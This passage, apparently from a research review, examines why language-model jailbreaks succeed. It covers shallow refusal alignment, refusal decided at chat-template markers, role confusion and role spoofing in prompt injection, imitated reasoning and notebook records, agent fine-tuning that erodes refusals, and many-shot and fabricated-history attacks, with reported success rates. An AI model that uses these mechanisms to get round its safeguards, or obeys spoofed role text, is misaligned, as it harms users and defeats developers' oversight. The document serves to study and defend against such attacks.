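Applying the results of these experiments to a real notebook record is an inference. Qi and colleagues placed tokens in the model's reply, whereas a user who pastes in a record changes only the input, and the model can still open its reply by addressing the user. Some results for code also fit poorly with shallow alignment. Under that account, a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so few harmful answers should begin that way. But many of a Qwen model's harmful answers to code-format requests began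 with a refusal.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data gives a model little practice at recovering after a reply starts badly. People who write example replies don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalized.

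*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training on an example reply pushes up each correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.05 and the push 0.95. A few words later the rest of the refusal is predictable, so p might be 0.99 and the push only 0.01. Training therefore changes the opening of a refusal much more than the rest.

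Lyu and colleagues' proof covers an idealized case where every token after some point has a probability above 1 − ε. At those positions, the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training would make to the token probabilities) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant for the model. This limit approaches zero as ε does. They give program code as the standard example of text that becomes this predictable. If so, a reply that has started as program output should be especially likely to continue that way.

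Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. They used 256 harmful requests and the base models of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 to track the probability of each next token in a refusal and in a harmful answer. In both, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, well short of near-certainty. They measured ordinary replies, so the figures don't show how strong the effect is in code.

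*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens over the course of the reply. It finds that formatting and structural elements make up most of the tokens that the base model still favours more than the safety-trained model does. Notebook labels and brackets are such elements, which may help to explain why the base model's behaviour persists in notebooks after safety training.

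It is less certain how far shallow alignment describes newer models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as a known property of current models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) interprets the evidence as consistent with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but not as showing that safety is merely a filter added on top.

The training method also makes a difference. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse using three methods: imitating example replies, imitating replies that first reason about safety, and learning from pairs of better and worse replies. In two of the models, the reasoning examples produced a refusal signal that built up gradually through the network's layers, while the other methods produced a peak in the middle. Spreading the signal out didn't guarantee protection. On a set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts,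 the Llama model failed 47.8% of the time after plain imitation, 45.3% after the reasoning examples and 21.8% after training on pairs. The version trained on pairs used a different mix of data, so the method may not account for all of the improvement. Qi and colleagues measured depth across the tokens of a reply, and a signal that is spread across layers isn't necessarily spread across tokens.

### The markers before the reply

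The last tokens a model reads before it replies are the chat template's markers. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models rely heavily on what they compute at these positions when deciding whether to refuse, an effect they call template-anchored safety alignment.

The researchers studied six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless instructions of equal length. When the instruction was harmful, the models' attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, shifted from the instruction towards the markers. To test whether this shift affected the models' decision to comply, the researchers replaced internal values in a harmful run with values from a harmless one. Replacing a few values at the markers moved the models strongly towards compliance, while doing the same at the instruction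 had much less effect.

In a further test, the researchers kept the instructions the same and changed only the values at the markers while the model replied to harmful requests. Compliance rose sharply. They also found that existing jailbreaks weakened the signal of harm at the markers when they succeeded, but left it close to its usual level when they failed.

A simulated session could work in the same way. The usual markers follow the user's record, and at those few positions the model has to assess whether the request is acceptable. If the record makes the harm less prominent there, the model is less likely to refuse, even if it represented the harm clearly while reading the record. This is still a prediction, because the jailbreaks that Leong and colleagues examined didn't include notebook records.

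*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) connects the markers to shallow alignment. When the researchers inserted the assistant marker again in the middle of a harmful reply, the model often began to refuse. Harmful replies were easy to distinguish from harmless ones using the model's internal state at the inserted marker, but not using its state at the last ordinary token. The model had information about the harm that wasn't affecting its reply. A long notebook output has no such marker after the start, so the point at which the model usually refuses doesn't recur.

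Leong and colleagues obtained a similar result without inserting any markers. They checked for the signal of harm throughout the reply and strengthened it wherever it appeared. This reduced the success rate of one automated attack on a Gemma 2 model from 94.3% to 11.9%. These results suggest that failing to refuse and failing to recognize harm are separate problems. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, an earlier study by Zhou, Yu and colleagues, supports this distinction. It found that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training rather than alignment.

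### Do different jailbreaks share a cause?

If all jailbreaks worked by weakening the same internal signal, a defender could detect both old and new formats by monitoring that signal. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether they do, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that used the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

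The probes did well on jailbreak methods included in their training data. With successes and failures balanced so that guessing would score 50%, accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and trained probes with one left out at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing, which means that the features that predicted success for the training jailbreaks predicted failure for the omitted one. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, whose probes transferred more reliably.

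Kirch and colleagues used their non-linear probes to adjust the model's internal state, and could nearly double the rate of harmful answers to plain requests or reduce it about as much as extra safety training did. This shows that the probes had found features that cause compliance. These features differed between jailbreak methods, so a probe trained on persona prompts might well miss a request written as a notebook record.

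Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for common causes across models instead. They ran 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models, with ten replies to each prompt. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's internal space. Similarity was then

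(neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The researchers also trained one model on another's replies to harmless prompts, which made the two models' internal representations more alike, raising similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. Jailbreaks then transferred better, even though the training included none of the other model's replies to harmful requests.

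Angell and colleagues' results don't require their conclusion that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and not merely because safety training fails to generalize. A model's representations determine which inputs it treats as similar, and therefore how far its refusal examples generalize. Two models with similar representations could have the same gaps for that reason, in which case shared representations would help explain mismatched generalization.

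The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their findings. Kirch and colleagues compared different jailbreaks within a model and found separate mechanisms, while Angell and colleagues compared models and found that similar ones fail on the same jailbreaks. A model could have many separate weaknesses and still share each of them with similar models. But if the mechanisms are separate, fixing one weakness may do little to fix the others, and the phrase "a deeper flaw" suggests a single underlying problem that the probes didn't find. For simulated sessions, the results together suggest that a record that jailbreaks one model is likely to jailbreak similar models, and that resistance to persona prompts is weak evidence of resistance to notebooks.

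### How agent training can weaken refusals

Developers who turn a chat model into an agent often fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the new work. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that this can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. They fine-tuned five models on coding tasks and compared them before and after.

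| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

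A model that gets better at coding will complete more harmful coding tasks even if its willingness to attempt them stays the same, so the refusal column is clearer evidence. Llama's success on harmless tasks didn't change here, which suggests that greater skill didn't cause its rise in harmful ones. However, another test in the same paper gives the fine-tuned Llama 84.3% on harmless tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive. For web browsing, the researchers fine-tuned only the three open models. All three completed more harmful tasks afterwards, but only Llama refused fewer. Refusals rose from 3.2% to 4.8% for GLM and from 3.2% to 12.7% for Qwen.

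Shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, is a plausible mechanism. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the web tests began with "I cannot", and 86% of those in the code tests began with "I can't". Agent examples teach a model to begin with an action, and after web training the most likely first tokens started the task. Qi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless examples of database queries. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 15.4%, but only to 3.2% when they restricted changes to the first five tokens. The damage depends on the model, as Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.8% under ordinary fine-tuning.

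Hahm and colleagues then tried starting every reply from the fine-tuned Llama agents with "I can't". In the web tests, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 100%. In the code tests, they rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, and the agent still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks, down from 63.4%. A refusal opening evidently has much less effect on what follows in code than in web tasks. The opening also cut success on harmless coding tasks from 84.3% to 46.8%.

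The proposed mitigation, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), adds a fixed opening to the agent's replies. To find it, a language model writes five candidates per round for 20 rounds, and software scores each one on how many harmful tasks the agent refuses and how many harmless tasks it completes. The best candidate is used. On average, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3 percentage points in web browsing and 44.6 points in coding, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points in each. Coding remained harder, with Llama refusing 35.6% of harmful tasks under PING and only 39.1% when a separate safety classifier was added.

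The fine-tuned agents still had some information about harm. Hahm and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless instructions and applied it to each token of a harmful web task. The average signal across the task indicated harm, but the signal was weak at the last token, just before the reply. A simple failure to recognize harmful requests doesn't easily explain this result, which fits the finding that the positions just before a reply strongly influence refusal. PING strengthened the signal at the last token.

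In the web tests, Llama's refusal rate depended on where the text was added. It was 79.4% with an optimized opening in the agent's own reply, and 14.3% with text optimized in the same way and added to the end of the user's message. But adding text to the user's message raised Gemini's refusal rate on harmful coding tasks to 69.5%. The researchers used that position because they couldn't insert text into Gemini's replies.

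## How does a model judge who is speaking?

Hahm and colleagues' agents responded differently to text in their own replies than to text in the user's message, so a model must keep some track of who wrote what. Ye and colleagues describe an effect called role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, although the model could in principle use the chat template's labels.

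A simulated session is an obvious candidate for this mistake, since a user writes the text but it looks like a program's output.

### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues measured role confusion with role probes. These work like the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained, but they predict a token's role. They use the token's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the model computes for it at each layer.

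To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 neutral passages, each 1,024 tokens long, from the kind of text used in pre-training. They made five copies of each passage and put a different role's markers around each copy: system message, user message, private reasoning, final answer and tool result. The words were the same in all five copies, so any consistent difference in the hidden states had to come from the markers. Real conversations would make poor training data because users tend to ask questions and assistants tend to answer them, so a probe could score well just by detecting questions.

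The model could still have inferred the role from position, because a final answer normally comes after some reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning before each final answer and matching filler at the start of the other copies. They left the filler and the markers out of the training data.

They trained a separate probe for each layer. For a token with hidden state h, the probe computes a score for each role r, using weights w and a constant b that training has set, and converts the scores into probabilities:

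P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. If private reasoning scores 2 and the other four roles score 0, the probability of reasoning is e² / (e² + 4), or about 65%. Ye and colleagues call this probability the token's CoTness, after "chain of thought", another name for private reasoning. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the same measure for the other roles. The five probabilities always add up to 100%, even for a passage that resembles none of the roles.

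The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on neutral text it hadn't seen and also identified the roles in real conversations, which its training data didn't include.

### When the style and the label disagree

The first detailed test used a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, answered a beginner's questions about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's private reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's questions and 5% for the final answers.

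Ye and colleagues then removed all the markers. The reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness, even though the probe had been trained only on the effect of markers. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, which labelled the reasoning as the user's words, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. A reasoning-like style seems to produce the same internal signal as the reasoning markers, and to outweigh the markers when the two conflict.

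One conversation with one model is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. This time they put each whole conversation inside a tool message and measured the text that users had written.

| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Toolness with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
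| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If a model relied on the label, Userness in the middle column would be near zero. Text in the assistant's style kept its score at least as well, with 85% to 98% Assistantness inside a tool message.

"Style" is meant broadly here, because the conversations still alternated between two speakers, which is also a clue to who is talking. The reasoning result may also be less general than the user result. Ye and colleagues report that all the models they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but that fewer did so for private reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b was especially good at it.

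### From a mistaken role to a harmful answer

Mistaking who is speaking is a safety problem only if it changes what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack that adds text imitating the model's own reasoning to a user message or a web page. Six OpenAI models answered at most 4% of 313 harmful requests when asked plainly, but about 60% on average when the imitation reasoning was added. The quality of the argument made little difference, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

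Style made a large difference to the average success rate, which fell from 61% to 10% when another language model reworded each imitation in ordinary prose but kept its argument. The researchers also changed one feature of the style at a time on gpt-oss-20b.

| What the rewording changed | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
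| The five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| The whole style | 20% | 10% |

CoTness and attack success fell together. The unaltered imitations had higher CoTness than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68% in the same attacks. Across 626 original and reworded attempts grouped by CoTness, the success rate ranged from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

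A second experiment tested the more common case of an injected command in a web page. Users have no single style to remove, so the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. They wrote 212 versions of this text, called frames, some of which stated or implied that the command came from a user, an assistant or a tool. An agent running gpt-oss-20b then had to summarize a page containing the command in one of these frames. Across 1,000 trials, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

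Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness predicts success only because frames that mention a user are more persuasive. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success from several factors at once. With the stated role held fixed, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds by e^0.601, or about 1.8, so the probe picked up something that the wording of the claim alone didn't explain.

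Leading closed models can now mostly resist the diagnostic attack, according to the write-up, but Ye and colleagues think the models do so by learning to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including their own reasoning.

### Recognizing a role or recognizing an attack

A model could ignore a command in a web page for two reasons. It might correctly perceive the page's role as a tool result, and then no command there should work, whatever its wording. Or it might have memorized what attacks look like, which would leave it exposed to any attack that looks different. A test made of familiar attacks would give the same score in either case.

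Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, distinguished between a model responding to who wrote an instruction and one responding only to its wording, and devised a way to tell the two apart. They took a version of GPT-3.5 trained to give system messages priority over user messages. The system message listed some requests to refuse, and the researchers added a line telling the model to ignore those limits. Developers may lift their own limits, so the model should obey the line in the system message but not in the user's. The trained model refused 99.2% of the time with the line in the system message and 99.8% with it in the user's. Before this training, the figures were 74% and 100%. Training had made the model almost always refuse when the line appeared, and less sensitive to who had written it.

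Wang and colleagues then tried to teach roles without showing the model any attacks. In about 2,300 training examples, the system message gave a task and the user's message was ambiguous. One task was to say whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply was "Hypothetical", because the user's text was data to classify, not a question to answer. After training, a Llama 3 model resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%, but only 33% of two harder sets.

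The model had learned two shortcuts. The first was to rely on the type of task. Grammar checks and similar jobs had always been in the system message, so the model followed them wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the system and user texts in new examples, its replies hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance on the two harder sets to 96% and 72%.

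The second shortcut was closeness to the start of the text. In one test, the retrained model was always right when its main instruction came first, but right less than half the time after the researchers put a few harmless sentences in front of it. Those sentences were part of the system message too, so they shouldn't have mattered. Moving the instruction further from the start, either with blank tokens or by changing only its position numbers, had a similar effect.

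Ye and colleagues found the same shortcut with their probes. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% Systemness, while a correctly labelled system message that began at token 100 scored only about 5%.

More training examples can remove a known shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect a model to find others as long as the genuine signal is weak. To strengthen that signal, they changed the tokens' position numbers, which the model uses to work out word order. They left a gap of d between the system message and the user's, so if the system message ends at position 8, the user's starts at 9 + d instead of 9. The best gap was 512 for the Llama model and 256 for a Gemma model. They then fine-tuned the models with the new numbering.

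The Llama model trained with the gap on the original examples resisted 62% of attempts to extract its instructions, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its resistance to attempts to hijack its task rose only from 33% to 37%, and on the easiest set it fell from 90% to 85%. The Gemma model's resistance rose from 70% to 92% for extraction and from 37% to 50% for hijacking. The gap also reduced reliance on how close text was to the start, and it lowered the Llama model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most two points.

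A gap in the numbering has an advantage over a change of wording because software sets the numbers and a user can't type them. If the gap worked for every role, it would mark an entire pasted notebook as user text, whatever the notebook looked like. But Wang and colleagues tested it only between system and user messages, and only on two fairly small models.

### Content and structure

Ye and colleagues explain a model's judgement of who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that they rely on two kinds of false cue. The first is content, such as the style and meaning of a message, and the second is structure, meaning anything that looks like the start or end of a message. Only the template's real markers are reliable, but ordinary text can resemble them.

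To separate the effects of content and structure, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, a single message contained the text of several real messages from different speakers, so the content was misleading. In the other, the messages held random web text, and the only false cue was an imitation of the template. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but often failed on imitated structure, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they phrased the question.

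Training a model to resist one kind of false cue, whether imitated structure or misleading content, may not teach it to resist the other. The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed every test of either kind, once on each kind. Both versions then scored 100% on new examples of the kind they had trained on. The version trained on structure still scored 0% on misleading content. The version trained on content scored 36.2% on most imitated structures and 0% on imitations of Qwen's own template. A model can therefore learn to ignore one cue by relying more on another, much as Wang and colleagues' model switched from task type to position.

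Injections are most effective when they combine false content with false structure. Edelman and colleagues built a test in which the real user's tasks and the attacker's came from the same pool, so a model couldn't reject the attacker's task for looking malicious. Injections that imitated a user in both ways succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 72.5% of the time on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This test suggests newer models still don't identify roles reliably, though they may have learned to resist particular attacks.

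### Does role confusion cause the failure?

A probe's score can predict whether an attack succeeds without measuring the cause of that success. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show that a patient is ill, though cooling the thermometer won't cure the patient. Perhaps a reasoning-like style raises CoTness and separately makes the model comply.

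The style-removal experiment partly answers this objection. Success fell when the researchers changed the style, so the style, or something that changed with it, affects what the model does. Since the rewording kept the argument, and absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, persuasion is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that style has this effect by changing which role the model perceives. Rewording changes many things at once, as Charles Ye conceded in a reply to Mogford under the name charlescye. The single-feature edits support the role explanation, because several different changes lowered CoTness and success in nearly the same order. However, the same pattern would appear if both depended only on how much of the style was left.

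Mogford tried to settle the question by changing the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b directly, using 16 harmful questions. Pushing the states along the probe's reasoning direction barely affected compliance. Pushing them along a direction chosen specifically to separate compliance from refusal also had little effect, so the method was too weak to show anything. Replacing the hidden states of the imitation reasoning with those of the reworded version reduced success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect, so the drop can't be attributed to role.

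Two of Mogford's other findings count against the probe. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded text lay outside the directions the probe uses, and CoTness no longer predicted success among texts of the same style. charlescye accepts that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's sense of role and says that his team's attempts at steering weren't robust.

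This doesn't rule out an internal sense of role that affects behaviour. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model would follow the system message or the user when their formatting instructions were incompatible. The best probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the type of conflict and how each instruction was phrased. However, a direction that predicts behaviour well can be a poor way to change it. On a smaller set of conflicts, pushing the model along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 13.2% to 15.6%. A different direction, the average of four probes trained on separate conflicts, raised it to 53.0%.

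Ye's main reply relies on the agent experiment and uses instrumental variables, a method from economics. If researchers can't adjust a suspected cause directly, they can adjust something that influences it and see whether the outcome changes. Here the suspected cause is role confusion, and the researchers adjust the frame around the command. The command stays the same, and the model acts only after reading it, so success can't cause the rise in Userness.

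The method works only if the frame affects whether the model obeys through role alone. Ye argues that any hidden factor would have to respond to the real markers, respond to false claims about the speaker, and influence whether the model obeys, and that such a factor would just be role or a part of it. This argument is persuasive if "role" means everything a model infers from the markers, but less so if it means who is speaking. For instance, a frame that makes a command look like a log entry might suggest that someone has already carried it out.

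Two other results make role confusion more plausible. Edelman and colleagues asked two open models who had sent each part of a tool result. The models named the wrong source for the injections that had fooled them, and only for those. We would expect this if the models had mistaken the speaker, whereas a model that identified the speaker and obeyed anyway should have given the right answer.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to two further models and measured how well the scores separated attacks from harmless inputs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. For the Gemma model, it was 0.802 and 0.757. A classifier trained to detect injections was better at spotting the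 failed attacks. Role scores therefore seem more related to whether an attack works than to whether one is present. But Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness instead of Userness, used a single prompt format, and acknowledge that wording or length could explain some of the difference.

A model probably judges who is speaking, and that judgement probably affects whether it obeys. The evidence that the probe's directions cause this effect is much weaker. That may not matter for detection. Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, and the probes detected more than 99% of the injections that had succeeded against two open models, with no false alarms in the test set. Repairing a model is harder because it requires changing the cause.

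### Imitated interpreter output

Ye and colleagues tested text that sounded like private reasoning, a user or an assistant. They didn't test whether a model mistakes interpreter output typed by a user for a tool result, so applying role confusion to simulated sessions is an inference.

Program output has a very recognizable layout, so a model may well mistake text that imitates it for real output. Text can gain authority by imitating reasoning or a user, but tool results have no authority to give orders. In the regression on the agent trials, frames that attributed the command to a tool had about half the odds of success of frames that attributed it to an assistant, at the same level of Userness. On that evidence, a command should become weaker when the model mistakes it for interpreter output.

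The confusion might make a simulated session more effective in two other ways. First, models learn to use tool results as information, so a model might take a made-up output line as fact. For example, if a notebook appeared to run a check and print that the rule against naming fruit was off, the model might accept this even though it would question the same claim from a user. Second, a message's role indicates what kind of text belongs in it. If the model represents the record as machine output, it may be more likely to continue with another line of output than with a refusal addressed to a person. Neither effect has been tested directly.

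In the closest existing measurement, Edelman and colleagues plotted one probe's score for every token of an injection that imitated a whole exchange between a user, an assistant and a tool. The score rose on the imitated user and assistant parts but not on the imitated tool parts. Because the injection was inside a real tool result, the tool parts had the right label and a low score was correct. In a pasted session, by contrast, the tool-like text is inside a user message.

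A study of session transcripts could use the fruit rule again. Researchers would train role probes on neutral text as before, then check them on conversations with a real code interpreter. They would place the same notebook record in a tool message and in a user message, and describe the same session in prose in another user message. They would mainly measure the Toolness of the output lines. If it were nearly as high in the pasted notebook as in the real tool message, and much lower in the prose version, the model would be classifying the output by its layout. The researchers would also measure Assistantness, in case the model represents the output as its own writing. They would take separate measurements at the markers just before the reply, where Leong and colleagues found that refusal is largely determined.

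The second question is whether the scores predict when the model names a fruit. The study would need many notebooks in the same layout, since Mogford found that a probe can predict well across two styles but fail within each. To test for a cause, the researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model with a gap in the position numbers at every change of role, and another on the same examples without the gaps. If only the first copy showed lower Toolness for pasted output and broke the rule less often, role confusion would be a much stronger explanation. If Toolness fell but the model named fruit just as often, the more likely cause would be the demand for nothing but output.

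## What do earlier turns, errors and corrections add?

By the time a session record breaks off, it may contain a dozen earlier results, a half-finished line of output, or an error and its correction. Any of these can affect what a model writes next.

Suppose a system message gives a model a harmless rule, to answer only in French, and a user pastes in a notebook whose missing output is a day of the week. If twenty earlier outputs are in English, they favour another English output, an effect we can call precedent. If the last output breaks off after "Monday, Tuesday," then "Wednesday" fits best even without a longer pattern, an effect we can call consistency. If the notebook shows a French answer followed by an error message, as though the French were a fault, an English answer looks like the corrected version, an effect we can call repair.

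A real record can combine precedent, consistency and repair, but each should affect the model differently. The effect of precedent should grow with the number of examples, while the effect of consistency should depend mainly on the latest turn. The effect of repair should depend on whether the error concerns the refusal or something unrelated, such as a missing bracket.

### Precedent and the power law

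Precedent relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In an example from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a prompt pairs English words with their French translations, then gives another English word. The model translates that word, although the prompt contains no instruction to translate.

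Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested what happens when the examples show an assistant breaking its rules. They put invented dialogues of this kind into a single prompt, followed by a new harmful question. Five dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The probability of a harmful answer followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

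−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and E is an average over many test questions. The left side is large when the answer is very unlikely and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely, and K is a floor that the left side cannot fall below, however many examples are added. If K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, where C determines the line's height and α its slope.

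The table applies the law to the French rule, with invented numbers and K set to zero. It gives the chance that the model answers "Thursday" instead of "jeudi".

| Earlier answers in English | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1.0% |

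With 16 examples, the first set of numbers gives 8 × 16^(−0.5) = 2, and e^(−2) is about 13.5%. Doubling C makes the rule look far more secure at the start, but quadrupling the number of examples cancels the gain. Lowering α keeps the rule fairly secure even after 256 examples.

Ordinary safety training worked like doubling C, making harmful answers less likely at the start without reducing α. Training a model specifically to refuse such prompts "merely delayed the jailbreak", according to Anthropic's summary of the work, also called *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Larger models tended to have a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, which suggests that the jailbreak uses the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. If so, it could be difficult to remove the jailbreak without damaging that learning.

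In the test most relevant to notebooks, Anil and colleagues changed the format of the dialogues, for example by translating them or relabelling the speakers. This shifted the line up or down but barely changed its slope. Precedents might therefore work about as efficiently in a notebook as in a dialogue, although the test covered insults instead of dangerous requests and didn't include a code format. But precedent alone probably explains little of the effect of a notebook with two or three cells, since five whole dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0. Precedent could still add to other effects, because Anil and colleagues found that combining precedents with another jailbreak reduced the number needed.

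### Later work on precedent

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why training might only delay the effect. It treats the model as inferring which task the text comes from, starting with a prior probability for each task and updating it with every example.

As a simplified example, suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 that the record comes from an assistant that answers in English, and each English answer doubles them. After ten answers, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. If training makes the starting odds a thousand times lower, at 1 to 1,000,000, it takes twenty answers to reach about even odds, only ten more than before.

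Arora and colleagues' law fitted results from GPT-2 models as accurately as existing laws did. They also trained models to suppress a behaviour and then tried to restore it with examples, and the law accurately predicted when the behaviour would return.

Ackerman and Panickssery challenge the finding that training leaves the slope unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, some of which showed the assistant returning to its proper behaviour after a run of bad precedents. They measured the slope on four sets of test prompts that used imitation role labels. A negative slope means that more examples make the bad answer more likely. On prompts meant to draw insults, the slope rose from −0.013 to 0.005, so further examples no longer made insults more likely. On one set of harmful questions, it rose only from −0.022 to −0.013.

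The trained model resisted nearly all the longest attacks, but these contained at most 48 examples. For the harmful questions on which the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks might reappear at around 256 examples, which would need about four times as much text as the model can take in. Training can clearly weaken the effect of precedent more than the 2024 results suggested, but it is still unknown whether training removes the effect at all lengths. The model also kept its ability to learn harmless patterns from examples, so learning harmless patterns and following harmful ones are at least partly separable.

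Precedent can also make refusal more likely. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) found that adding even a few examples of safe behaviour significantly reduced the success of several jailbreaks. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), a single safe example placed after all the harmful ones substantially reduced their effect. One safe example is outnumbered by hundreds of harmful ones, so its position probably matters, as we would expect if the latest turn has a special influence.

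### Consistency with the last turn

Ackerman and Panickssery point out that assistant messages in training normally show the model following its rules, whereas user and tool messages can contain almost anything. An earlier assistant message in English therefore suggests that English is acceptable in this conversation. Because of role confusion, text that only sounds like the assistant may have the same effect. The earlier message may also be made up.

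Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, found that an invented conversation history drew restricted content from nearly every model they tested. Llama 2 was the notable exception. They also found that one disclosure could make related ones more likely. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, reported success rates of 89% on Llama 3.1 8B and 82% on GPT-4o after ten queries.

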